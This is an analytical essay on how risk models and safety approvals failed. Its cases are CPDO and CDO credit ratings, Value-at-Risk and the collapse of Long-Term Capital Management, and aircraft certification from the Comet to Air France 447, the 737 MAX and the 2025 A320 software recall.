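The constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) depended just as heavily on a model for its top rating, although it held no mortgages. It sold insurance against defaults in baskets of large companies, at first covering up to 15 times the money investors had put in. The price of this insurance is called the spread. When spreads rose, the CPDO lost money and increased its bets, because spreads had usually come back down. S&P rated the first CPDO AAA in 2006, although it paid investors two percentage points more than the rate at which banks lend to each other.

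Gordy and Willemann (2010), in *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations*, reran the agencies' models. S&P assumed that the spread moved randomly and drifted back towards about 40 basis points. Gordy and Willemann simulated 10 million one-year paths starting from the actual spread on March 20, 2007, which was 31.6, and none went above 102. The actual spread reached 144.5 in February 2008, about seven standard deviations above the model's prediction for that date.

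S&P's model failed even on data from before the crisis. From June 2004 to June 2007, a very quiet period, the variance of daily changes in the spread was nearly twice what the model assumed, and extreme changes were far more common than it implied. Anyone with three years of prices could have checked this before buying. A model from 2006 could not fairly be expected to predict the worst months of 2008, but Gordy and Willemann point out that spreads in late 2007 were roughly comparable to those of 2002.

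Moody's model also underestimated correlation. It assumed a correlation of 0.08 between changes in the spreads of A-rated and Baa-rated companies (Baa is Moody's name for BBB), while Gordy and Willemann measured 0.39 for 2001 to 2003 and 0.66 for the years just before the crisis. But correcting the correlation alone would not have made the rating reliable. Even when Gordy and Willemann raised the model's correlations to 0.6 and removed its limits on volatility, none of 20 million simulated paths reached the spreads seen in the crisis in every grade at once.

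For a security to get Moody's top rating, its modelled chance of default within a year had to be below 1 in 250,000. In March 2007 Moody's gave that rating to a CPDO that insured only financial companies, and the CPDO defaulted that November.

Other agencies had objected in time. Fitch concluded in an April 2007 report that the first CPDOs did not deserve even an AA rating. DBRS, a smaller agency, thought that reasonable models could justify AAA or BBB equally well.

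### Did the formula cause the crisis?

Salmon argues that the Gaussian copula, which the mathematician David Li introduced to the pricing of credit in 2000, was instrumental in the losses. He says that it reduced a hard problem to one number managers could understand, and that they ignored the warnings because they were making so much money. This is a fair description of the formula's appeal but a less convincing explanation of the crisis.

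Users of the Gaussian copula knew before the crisis that it was flawed. *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reports interviews from that time with bank and hedge-fund modellers. Of the five who gave an opinion of the formula, four were negative. The fifth defended it but admitted that it "doesn't have fat tails", and was trying out the t distribution. One common complaint was that matching market prices required a higher correlation for the top slice of a pool than for its middle slices, whereas a correct model would have fitted every slice with one correlation.

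Five interviews are a small sample, but published work supports them. In *Credit Models and the Crisis*, Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti (2009) point to warnings that they and others had published in 2006. As modellers, they had a reason to defend their profession, but the 2006 publications do exist. A pool of 125 companies has 7,750 pairwise correlations, and the market replaced them with a single correlation.

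Banks kept using the formula partly because their accountants and risk controllers used it. Traders who used a different model might not have been able to book a deal's expected profit on the first day, and their bonuses depended on that profit. Someone who reviewed only the mathematics would have missed this incentive.

The agencies didn't even follow their own models consistently. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) studied 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, using data from one of the big three agencies. On average, the AAA share of a CDO was 12.1 percentage points larger than the agency's model supported. The adjustments were largest for CDOs with the lowest modelled AAA shares. In the bottom fifth, the model supported 42.6% and the agency allowed 69.4%. CDOs with larger adjustments later had more downgrades, which is hard to explain if analysts were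 adding good information that the model lacked.

Griffin and Tang also found that, before April 2007, more than nine in ten of the AAA slices met only the agency's default standard for AA. They estimate that the slices would have been rated BBB on average if the agency had followed both its model and its standards. Arrangers could run the rating software themselves, so they could design pools to suit it.

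The inputs probably did more damage than the formula. In the large-pool example, doubling the default rate raises the chance of loss from 0.4% to 6.3%, a bigger increase than tripling the correlation causes. For mortgage CDOs, Brigo and colleagues blame the data more than the models. In the documents they saw for one huge mortgage pool, more than 2% of the properties were of unknown type. According to MacKenzie, the agencies did not use an explicit correlation in the first stage of rating, when they graded the underlying mortgage securities.

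The formula was still partly at fault. It turned a guess about correlation into a precise probability, which the agencies could report as a familiar letter grade. A copula with fatter tails would have produced lower ratings from the same inputs, but those ratings would still have been too high because the default rate was wrong.

### How much protection would have been enough?

A reviewer who cannot determine ρ can still ask how much protection the top slice would need under each plausible value. The large-pool formula gives the share of loans that must be able to default, with nothing repaid, before the top slice loses money, if its chance of loss is to stay at S&P's 0.36%:

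| Inputs | Protection needed for AAA |
|---|---|
| p = 5%, ρ = 0.1 | 20% |
| p = 5%, ρ = 0.3 | 42% |
| p = 10%, ρ = 0.3 | 59% |

The arranger can sell 80% of the pool as AAA with the first set of inputs, but only 41% with the last. Investors recover some money when mortgages default, so real CDOs would need less protection, but the differences would still be large. Arrangers made their profit by selling large AAA slices, so a cautious estimate could have made many deals not worth doing. Kai Gilkes, who had worked at rating agencies for ten years, told Salmon that if the agencies had built in a cushion for falling house prices, they would never have rated a single mortgage-backed CDO.

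## Does the risk figure rest on a quiet period? Value-at-Risk and Long-Term Capital Management

The default rates behind the mortgage securities came mostly from years of rising house prices. Traders who estimate risk from recent prices have the same problem, because a few calm years can make almost any portfolio look safe. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) never lost more than 2.9% in a month during its first four years, but it lost 44% in August 1998.

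### Calculating Value-at-Risk

LTCM and the large banks measured their risk with Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated probability over a stated period. For example, suppose a $100 million portfolio had these returns on its last 20 trading days, in per cent:

0.4, −0.2, 0.1, −0.6, 0.3, 0.5, −0.1, −0.9, 0.2, 0.7, −0.3, 0.0, 0.6, −1.1, 0.2, −0.4, 0.8, 0.1, −0.5, 0.2

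The one-day 95% VaR is the loss the portfolio should exceed on one day in 20. Only one day in this series was worse than −0.9%, so the VaR is $900,000. Some firms fit a bell curve instead. The average return is zero and the standard deviation is 0.52%, which gives a VaR of 1.645 × 0.52%, or about $850,000.

Neither figure shows how large the losses beyond the cut-off could be. If the worst day had cost 40% instead of 1.1%, the first method would still give $900,000. Stulz (2008), in *Risk Management Failures*, imagines a firm with a 99% VaR of $100 million whose losses exceed that amount on one day in 100, when it loses $10 billion. Anyone who counted only breaches would rate its risk management as excellent.

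VaR also misses any event that is absent from the sample. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, describes a hypothetical fund that sells options which pay out if the stock market falls sharply. The fund earns a steady income until that happens, so its past returns show almost no risk. Jorion proposes applying market movements to the fund's current holdings instead of studying its past returns. This would reveal the risk from the options only if the movements include a crash.

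### Convergence trades at 25 to 1

John Meriwether, a bond trader, started LTCM in 1994 with partners including the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. The fund mainly made convergence trades, betting that the prices of two similar assets would move closer together.

For example, two government bonds promise practically the same payments, but the newer one costs $100 and the older one $99 because the newer one is easier to sell. A fund buys $99 million of the older bonds. It also sells $100 million of the newer ones short, meaning it borrows them, sells them and must buy them back later. A change in interest rates moves both prices about equally. When the prices meet, the fund has made $1 million.

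That is a small profit on $100 million, so the fund borrows most of the money. If it puts in $4 million of its own, it earns 25%. But if the gap first widens from $1 to $5, the fund has lost $4 million on paper, which is all its capital. Its lenders demand more collateral as the loss grows, and the fund can go bankrupt on a trade that would eventually have paid off. Similarly, a whole fund at 25-to-1 leverage has $25 of assets for every $1 of its own, so a 4% fall in those assets, with no offsetting gain on what it has sold short, wipes out its equity.

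LTCM's investors earned more than 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996, but only 17% in 1997. At the end of 1997 the fund returned about 36% of its $7.4 billion in capital to investors, leaving roughly $4.7 billion. According to Stulz, the managers wanted the higher returns of earlier years, and could make the same trades with less capital by borrowing more. Leverage in early 1998 was about 27 to 1, so a net loss of 3.7% of assets would have wiped out the fund. If the fund had kept the $7.4 billion and held the same assets, its leverage would have been about 17 to 1, and it could have lost up to 5.8% of assets before being wiped out.

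Most hedge funds that reported to the American futures regulator had leverage below 2 to 1, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). But MacKenzie points out in *Arbitrage*, which draws on interviews with LTCM's partners and their rivals, that the five largest investment banks also averaged 27 to 1 at the end of 1998. He argues that leverage explains why LTCM was vulnerable, but not what caused its losses. Scholes later took a harsher view, saying in *LTCM had ‘too much risk to be sustainable’ says Myron Scholes* that the fund's risk and leverage made its collapse far more likely than markets recognised.

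### LTCM's own estimate of its risk

LTCM had told investors to expect an annual volatility (the standard deviation of returns) of 20%. Its risk model gave 14.5%, and the actual figure before the crisis was 11%, so the partners had some reason to think they were being careful.

If monthly returns are independent, an annual standard deviation of 14.5% corresponds to about 4.2% a month, which makes the August 1998 loss more than ten standard deviations. With an annual standard deviation of 20%, the loss was still 7.6 standard deviations. If returns follow a bell curve, a monthly loss of seven standard deviations or more should happen about once in 65 billion years.

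### From the Russian default to the rescue

On August 17, 1998, Russia defaulted on bonds in its own currency. Investors rushed into safe assets that were easy to sell, often the ones LTCM had sold short. LTCM had little money in Russia, but on August 21 alone it lost $550 million.

The fund survived its 44% loss in August. It still had about $4 billion of working capital, including a credit line, and was using only $2.1 billion of that to finance its positions. On September 2, Meriwether faxed investors a letter that estimated the loss and invited them to put in more money, and it was on the internet within minutes.

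Banks that had bought options from LTCM now expected it to fail. The options had no clear market price, so each bank could value them at the high end of a wide range and require LTCM to hand over more collateral. According to MacKenzie, this cost the fund around $1 billion, nearly half of its September losses.

By September 20, LTCM could not survive without outside help. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought LTCM's largest trading partners together, and 14 banks put in $3.6 billion of their own money in return for 90% of the fund. The original investors and partners were left with $400 million, about a tenth of what their holdings had recently been worth.

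Many of the trades were sound. One was a bet that the shares of Royal Dutch and Shell, which were claims on the same group's income, would move closer in price. The premium on Royal Dutch rose from about 8% in 1997 to more than 17% during the crisis, and disappeared in 2001.

### Four errors in the risk model

Jorion (2000) concludes in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management* that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on short-term history and concentrated its risks. The fund also used the same table of volatilities and correlations to choose its positions and to measure their risk. The correlations came from five years of data, which would not have included the 1987 stock market crash.

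LTCM's partners knew that history was an imperfect guide, so they tested the portfolio against imagined disasters, such as a default by Italy, and raised the historical figures to be safe. One important figure was the swap spread, the gap between the fixed rate on an interest-rate swap (a contract to exchange fixed for variable interest) and the yield on a similar government bond. In calm years, its standard deviation in the United States had been 12 basis points (0.12 percentage points) a year, and LTCM assumed 15. That 25% margin gave too little protection when the average American spread rose by 23 basis points between June–July and September 1998.

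The second error was in the correlations. LTCM had measured 0.1 or less between its positions and ran analyses at about 0.3, but in the crisis the correlations rose to around 0.7. For n positions of equal size, each with volatility σ, the volatility of the portfolio is

σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. LTCM had 13 major positions. If they had been equal, a rise in ρ from 0.3 to 0.7 would have increased the portfolio's volatility by 43%, from 14.5% to about 21% a year. The August loss would still have been more than seven standard deviations. The higher correlations therefore explain only part of the loss, and the individual positions must also have moved much further than the model allowed.

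Many of the positions were also too large to sell. A daily VaR is useful if a firm can sell or hedge within about a day. If daily losses are independent, risk grows with the square root of time, so a position with a one-day VaR of $1 million has a VaR of about $7.7 million over 60 trading days. Even the larger figure excludes the effect of the sale on the price. A hedge-fund manager told MacKenzie that dealers stopped answering their phones or quoted ridiculous prices.

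MacKenzie's own explanation is the fourth error, overlooking other firms with the same trades. LTCM's profits had attracted imitators, and in January 1998 a new fund raised $700 million in a month from investors LTCM had turned away. In July, Salomon Brothers, Meriwether's former employer, closed its American arbitrage desk and quickly sold the positions. The sales caused losses at every firm with similar trades, weeks before Russia defaulted.

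Swap spreads widened by 23 basis points in the United States and 40 in Britain, where LTCM had bet that they would narrow, but by only 6 in France, where it had bet that they would widen. If investors had only wanted safer assets, the spreads should have widened by similar amounts in all three countries. Investors rushed to safety again after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but much less money was in convergence trades by then, and LTCM's successor fund roughly broke even that month.

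I find this persuasive, though the price data came from the successor fund, which had an interest in the explanation. The pattern also fits a run on LTCM alone, in which traders marked down whatever they believed it held. MacKenzie acknowledges that the two cannot be told apart from prices alone. Either way, the losses depended on what other traders did, which LTCM's model had left out.

### When one fund's sale is another fund's loss

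Suppose ten funds each hold $1 billion of the same bond, and each $1 billion sold lowers the price by 2 percentage points. The first fund sells its holding when the price has fallen 3%, the second at 5%, the third at 7%, and so on up to 21% for the tenth. Bad news then lowers the price by 3%. The first fund sells, which brings the total fall to 5% and makes the second fund sell. This continues until all ten have sold and the price is down 23%.

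If the tenth fund had been the only holder, it would have lost 3% and kept the bond. The other 20 percentage points of its loss come from its competitors, and price data from before they bought the bond would not show that risk. The risk is greater when funds use similar models, because they tend to buy the same things and reach their limits at about the same time.

Some critics blamed VaR for the selling in 1998. A trader told MacKenzie that accountants at some investment banks closed positions once they hit their risk limits. Jorion replies in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* (2002) that banks' capital requirements changed far too slowly to cause panic. Banks had to hold capital of at least three times their average VaR over the last 60 trading days, and calculate VaR from at least a year of data. By one standard method, the requirement for a fixed holding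 of American shares peaked only at the end of November, after the crisis had passed. The daily trading results of six large American banks also had an average correlation of only 0.12 between January 1998 and March 2000.

Jorion's calculation is good evidence that the official capital rules did not cause the selling, but much weaker evidence about the internal limits of investment banks and hedge funds, which those rules did not cover. Managers and investors can also lose their nerve without any formula. One large British bank abandoned its bet on swap spreads because a manager disliked the daily swings.

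### The breaches of 2007

A bank can test its VaR by counting breaches, the days on which it lost more than the VaR. Jorion's 2009 paper gives the counts for five banks:

| Bank | VaR level | Breaches expected in a year | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 13 | 0 | 27 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 3 | 2 | 9 |
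| UBS | 99% | 3 | 0 | 29 |

The 2006 figures were also a poor fit. Bear Stearns had no breaches of its 95% VaR that year. If the VaR had been accurate and trading days independent, the chance of that would have been about 3 in a million. The VaR was too high for the calm of 2006, and a reviewer who looked only for too many breaches would have been reassured just before it proved too low in 2007.

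Many banks estimated volatility from the last year of prices, so their models reacted slowly to changes in volatility. The daily volatility of American shares averaged 0.7% from 2004 to 2006. If it had suddenly doubled to 1.4%, a one-year average would have risen only to about 0.8% after 25 trading days. Losses would then have exceeded a 99% VaR based on a bell curve with 0.8% volatility on about 9% of days instead of 1%.

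UBS made another mistake that better volatility estimates would not have fixed. It treated AAA-rated mortgage slices like ordinary AAA company bonds, and lost $19 billion on mortgage securities in 2007. Goldman Sachs, by contrast, noticed in December 2006 that its mortgage desk had exceeded its VaR several days in a row, investigated, and cut its exposure.

Goldman was less successful elsewhere. In August 2007 its chief financial officer, David Viniar, explained heavy losses at one of its hedge funds by saying that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated how often a bell curve would produce such losses:

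| Daily loss of at least | Expected once in |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 3 years |
| 5 standard deviations | 14,000 years |
| 7 standard deviations | 3.1 billion years |
| 25 standard deviations | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

Dowd and colleagues go too far in dismissing the defence that real losses have fatter tails than a bell curve. They say the probability would still be negligible, but with the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the fat-tailed curve mentioned in connection with mortgages, a 25-standard-deviation loss comes about once in 2,000 years. A bank could conceivably be that unlucky once. But several such days in a row would still be extremely unlikely if the days were independent, so the standard deviation Viniar was using was almost certainly much too small for August 2007.

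### Can a huge loss be bad luck?

Stulz argues that a large loss does not prove risk management failed. He imagines LTCM's managers in January 1998 with a 99% chance of earning 25% and a 1% chance of losing 70%. The expected return is about 24%, and they might reasonably accept the bet. If they then lose 70%, they were unlucky, but their risk measurement was correct. If the true chance of the loss was instead 25%, the expected return was only 1.25%, and the measurement was badly wrong. Stulz says we learn nothing from the loss itself about which case applied.

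Stulz overstates a good point here. A 70% loss is 25 times as likely in the second case, where its true chance is 25% a year, as in the first, where it is 1%. If a reviewer starts with a 10% suspicion that the true chance is 25%, then sees four good years followed by the loss, that suspicion should rise to about 48%. This is far from proof, and Stulz is right that an investigator should examine what the managers knew and how they used it.

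Jorion agrees with Stulz that good risk management can't prevent every loss. For example, a portfolio that moves half as much as the American stock market should have lost about 19% in 2008, when the market fell 38%. The market had fallen 43% in 1931, so the owner could have known about the risk and accepted it. But Jorion considers UBS's 29 breaches, when two or three were expected, decisive evidence that its system was flawed.

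### Stressed periods and expected shortfall

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, responded in 2009 by adding a second VaR, calculated from a year of severe market stress. Its rules completed in 2019 replace VaR in the capital calculation with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. In the 20-day example, the worst 5% of days is a single day, so the 95% expected shortfall is $1.1 million. If the loss that day had been 40%, the expected shortfall would be $40 million.

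Banks must calculate expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, using data from a period of stress, and allow 10 to 120 days for selling, depending on the asset. They still count VaR breaches for the whole bank and for each trading desk. A desk with too many breaches loses permission to use its own model for setting capital.

Switching from VaR to expected shortfall can change the risk figure only slightly. For a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. For a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, expected shortfall at these levels is about 7% higher than VaR. The choice of period can matter far more, since using a stressed year with twice the recent volatility doubles either figure.

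At the start of 2026, Japan and Canada were applying the new rules. The European Union had postponed them to January 2027. Britain also planned to start in January 2027, but to delay the part covering banks' own models until 2028. The United States had not adopted the version its regulators proposed in 2023.

A stressed period must still come from the past, and it may not include the trades that are crowded today. The Basel Committee also recommends reverse stress tests, in which a bank starts from its own failure and asks what could cause it. LTCM's partners could have done this in early 1998 by asking what would produce a net loss of 3.7% of assets. To answer, they would have had to estimate how many other firms held the same trades and how soon those firms would be forced to sell.

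## Do operating conditions still match the certificate? Aircraft

Unlike a bank, which recalculates its risk figure every day, an aircraft manufacturer demonstrates the safety of a design once, before it carries passengers. Airlines may then fly that design for decades. If the flights differ from the conditions of the demonstration, the approval remains formally valid but is now little guide to the risk.

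### What a type certificate covers

To get a type certificate, a manufacturer has to show an aviation authority that a design complies with the authority's rules. The certification envelope is the set of conditions under which it has shown this. For loads, engineers calculate the greatest force that the structure should meet in service, and the structure must bear 1.5 times that force. For icing, the rules specify ranges of altitude, temperature and water content. The manufacturer must also consider equipment failures, which engineers put into classes according to their effect:

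| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1 billion, and no single failure may cause it |

The effect of a fault often depends on what the pilots do, so the manufacturer has to assume a response. If it assumes that the pilots will quickly recognise and deal with the fault, the fault may count as major rather than catastrophic. The manufacturer then needs much less evidence that the fault is rare.

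### The Comet's pressure cabin

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. On January 10, 1954, one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights while engineers made dozens of changes, mostly to guard against causes such as fire. It resumed them on March 23, and on April 8 another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. The British government withdrew the Comet's certificate within days.

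The cause was metal fatigue. A load far too small to break a piece of metal at once can start a tiny crack if repeated often enough, and each further repetition makes the crack longer. A paper clip breaks in a similar way after being bent back and forth a few times. The Comet flew much higher than earlier airliners, and on every flight the air pressure inside stretched the cabin's thin skin and then released it. The stress was greatest at the corners of windows and other openings.

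De Havilland designed the cabin to withstand more than twice its working pressure and expected this strength to prevent fatigue as well. In 1953, when the Comet was already in service, the company tested this by repeatedly pressurising a section of cabin until the skin cracked at a window corner. The crack appeared after about 18,000 cycles, well beyond the roughly 10,000 flights expected of each aircraft.

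Investigators at Farnborough then put a Comet that had already made 1,221 pressurised flights into a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate more flights. The cabin failed after 1,836 further cycles.

| Cabin | Pressure cycles before failure |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | About 18,000 |
| Comet in the Farnborough tank | 3,057 |
| Comet lost near Elba | 1,290 |
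| Comet lost near Naples | 900 |

The test section had lasted so long partly because de Havilland had used it earlier for strength tests, at up to twice the working pressure. Suppose the metal at a window corner starts to stretch permanently at a stress of 100 units, and ordinary flight brings it to 70. Double pressure would bring it to 140, but the metal stretches instead, and the stress stops at 100. When the pressure is released, the stress falls by 140, to −40, because the surrounding metal now squeezes the stretched corner. Ordinary flight then brings the stress to only 30 instead of 70, so a crack takes much longer to start and grow.

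The Comets in service had not had this treatment. Manufacturers tested each new cabin at only about a third above working pressure, which in the example produces a stress of 93, too low to stretch the corner. The strength tests had therefore made the specimen unlike the aircraft it represented, even though they seemed to be an extra precaution.

Fatigue life also varies widely between apparently identical parts, so engineers now often divide the life of a single specimen by a safety factor of three to five. Dividing 18,000 by five gives 3,600, still four times the life of the Comet lost near Naples, so a larger safety factor would have been a poor substitute for testing an ordinary cabin.

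### Ice crystals and Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had blocked the plane's pitot probes. These forward-facing tubes measure the pressure of the oncoming air, which computers use to calculate the airspeed.

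That pressure rises roughly with the square of the speed. The speed on the captain's display fell from about 275 knots to 60, so the probe was registering only about 5% of the true pressure. The A330 had three probes so that the computers could reject a faulty reading that disagreed with the other two, but the same icing affected all three, a common-cause failure. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling. The pilots then pulled the aircraft into a climb and it stalled. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never regained control.

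The probes had passed their icing tests. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, describes the European rules as covering continuous cloud up to 22,000 feet and −30°C, and intermittent cloud up to 30,000 feet and −40°C. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet. The rules also addressed supercooled water, which stays liquid below its normal freezing point and freezes when it touches something. High storm clouds contain crystals that are already frozen. These bounce off a cold wing but can collect inside a probe faster than its heater melts them. The tests would therefore have needed to include ice crystals as well as wider altitude and temperature ranges.

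Airbus required its probes to pass tougher tests than those in the rules, but these still didn't represent the worst ice-crystal conditions. BEA found that the size of the crystals in such clouds was poorly known, which made it hard for the rule-writers to specify a realistic test.

The incidents were easier to notice than the ice crystals. Airbus later identified 32 cases between November 2003 and June 2009 in which ice had probably blocked at least two probes. There were fewer than three a year before 2008, then 11 in 2008 and ten in the first five months of 2009, equivalent to 24 a year. Better reporting may explain some of that rise, but a rise this steep still deserved an urgent investigation.

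People at Airbus, Air France and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) knew of the problem. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that EASA had recognised how serious the icing was but had decided not to require new probes. Air France had chosen to replace its probes anyway, and the first new ones arrived less than a week before the crash.

The earlier incidents had all ended safely, which supported the view that pilots could cope. Airbus had classed the loss of reliable airspeed as major, assuming that the crew would recognise it and apply the procedure. But investigators examined 13 of the earlier incidents in detail and found that few crews had applied the procedure from memory as intended. The flights had ended safely mostly because the pilots did little while the ice cleared. Anyone who had looked at how the crews behaved, as well as whether they landed, could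 have seen that the assumption was weak.

Icing rules had also drawn earlier warnings. BART's *Safety Sense* (2020), an aviation safety column, cites a 1996 American recommendation that manufacturers give pilots a way to tell when icing might exceed an aircraft's certification limits. The recommendation raised the general problem that a crew could leave the certified conditions without knowing it, though it followed a crash caused by freezing drizzle and did not predict blocked probes at 35,000 feet.

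Within three months of the crash, EASA ordered airlines to replace the type of probe involved. The United States added ice crystals to its certification rules in 2014, and Europe did so in 2015.

A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023 because it found no proof that their mistakes had caused the crash. In May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). It found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and that Air France had failed to train its pilots for it. Airbus said it would appeal. The companies still blame the pilots, who certainly made serious errors. But a manufacturer that relies on pilots to make a fault survivable also has to analyse the errors they are likely to make.

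### What Boeing expected of pilots on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an update of a 1960s aircraft, with larger engines mounted further forward. In some manoeuvres, the engines tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by turning the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In Boeing's first design, MCAS could turn the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. When test pilots found that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. If the sensor still showed a dangerous angle after a pilot had countered the movement, MCAS waited five seconds and turned the stabiliser again.

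Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would notice the nose dropping, pull back within a few seconds, correct the stabiliser with a switch on the control column and, if the movement continued, turn off the motor. Crews already trained for a stabiliser motor that wouldn't stop. The "major" rating allowed Boeing to rely on a single sensor and omit the more rigorous failure analysis required for higher ratings.

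Much depended on the rating. There were 387 MAX aircraft in service by March 2019. If each flew eight hours a day, the fleet would fly about 1.1 million hours a year, and a failure occurring at the maximum rate allowed for the major class would happen about 11 times a year. If crews failed to recover in one case out of ten, there would be roughly one crash a year.

Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. American investigators pointed out in September 2019 that it had not simulated the faulty sensor that would cause the movement, so the test pilots never saw the fault's other effects. Those effects appeared on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The captain's control column began shaking at take-off to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the two pilots' instruments showed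 different speeds and altitudes. MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual, then pushed the nose down more than 20 times, with pauses that made it look unlike the failure they had trained for.

The crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 killed another 157 people on March 10, 2019. The pilots knew about MCAS from warnings issued after the first accident, and turned off the stabiliser motor. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report in 2022. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS had played a central part but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance, including the failure to reduce engine power.

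Both sides had a case, but the certification argument required ordinary crews to recover reliably. Three crews faced the failure in airline service, and only one landed. That crew was flying the Lion Air aircraft the evening before it crashed, and had an extra pilot in the cockpit.

The 2019 Indonesian report says that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, was more critical of the process. Boeing had spread information about MCAS over several documents, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) never assessed it as one complete function. The panel also thought the FAA might have examined MCAS more closely if it had known how the design had changed. The early description was of a much weaker system than the one on passenger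 flights.

### The A320 software that airlines had to remove

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot corrected the movement within about five seconds and the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa, Florida.

The airline's maintenance report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, identified a fault in one of the two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Mechanics replaced the computer, the system passed its test, and no further faults appeared. The event might not have been examined further if no one had reported it to investigators.

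On November 28, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data "critical to the functioning of flight controls". The weakness affected ELACs running software version L104. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the computer could, in the worst case, move the elevator far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. EASA ordered airlines to fix the affected aircraft before their next passenger flight.

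The fix was to return to the earlier version, L103+. For about two-thirds of the aircraft this meant only reloading software, industry sources told RNZ (2025), while others needed different computers. By December 1, fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the fix, according to a second Airbus statement (2025). AeroMorning, a trade site, reports that Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight, so a safety improvement had apparently introduced a new danger that could not have appeared in the earlier version's record.

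A fast radiation particle can hit a computer chip and change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse, which engineers call a single event upset. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, from a Belgian space-weather centre, reports that no burst of solar protons was under way on October 30 and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. Airbus had reached its explanation by ruling out other scenarios in tests on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts. That is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't exclude causes Airbus didn't test.

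Such upsets are probably common. SIDC cites an estimate of about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of memory during a solar storm on November 11, when radiation at cruising altitude reached nearly ten times its usual level. If errors rise in proportion to radiation, the normal rate is about 6. At that rate, a fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each with one megabyte of exposed memory and flying eight hours a day, would have nearly 300 errors a day, almost all of them harmless.

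Engineers design aircraft computers to keep such upsets harmless, as Daniels (2026) describes in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* They run the same calculation on several computers and compare the answers, or keep three copies of important values so that two good ones can correct a bad one. Daniels, who has developed aircraft software, suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not check, though he says this is a guess.

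The official findings are still cautious. The preliminary text from American investigators, which the unofficial site NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces, calls the ELAC software's design a possible contributing factor. EASA's directive of July 2026, which replaced the emergency order, also calls an ELAC malfunction a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. The directive still bars airlines from reinstalling L104 on the corrected aircraft, but allows newer computers that Airbus has approved.

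It was sensible to remove L104 before anyone was sure of the cause, because the earlier version was available and the fault could have led to the loss of an aircraft. If radiation was the trigger, waiting would have left the fleet exposed to the next solar storm. The storm of November 11 was much weaker than one recorded in 1956.

### How long the warnings accumulated

| Case | First clear warning | What followed | Time between them |
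|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Crash near Elba, January 1954 | Second crash, April 1954 | 3 months |
| Air France 447 | First of the 32 icing incidents, November 2003 | Crash, June 2009 | 5½ years |
| 737 MAX, first crash | Previous flight of the same aircraft, October 28, 2018 | Crash, October 29, 2018 | 1 day |
| 737 MAX, second crash | Lion Air crash, October 2018 | Crash, March 2019 | 4½ months |
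| A320 | Injuries on JetBlue flight, October 30, 2025 | Correction, November 28, 2025 | 29 days |

The A320 entry may be too favorable to the companies involved. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, Thales, and allege that the airline already knew of a recurring fault. No court has tested this allegation, but if it is true, the warnings began earlier.

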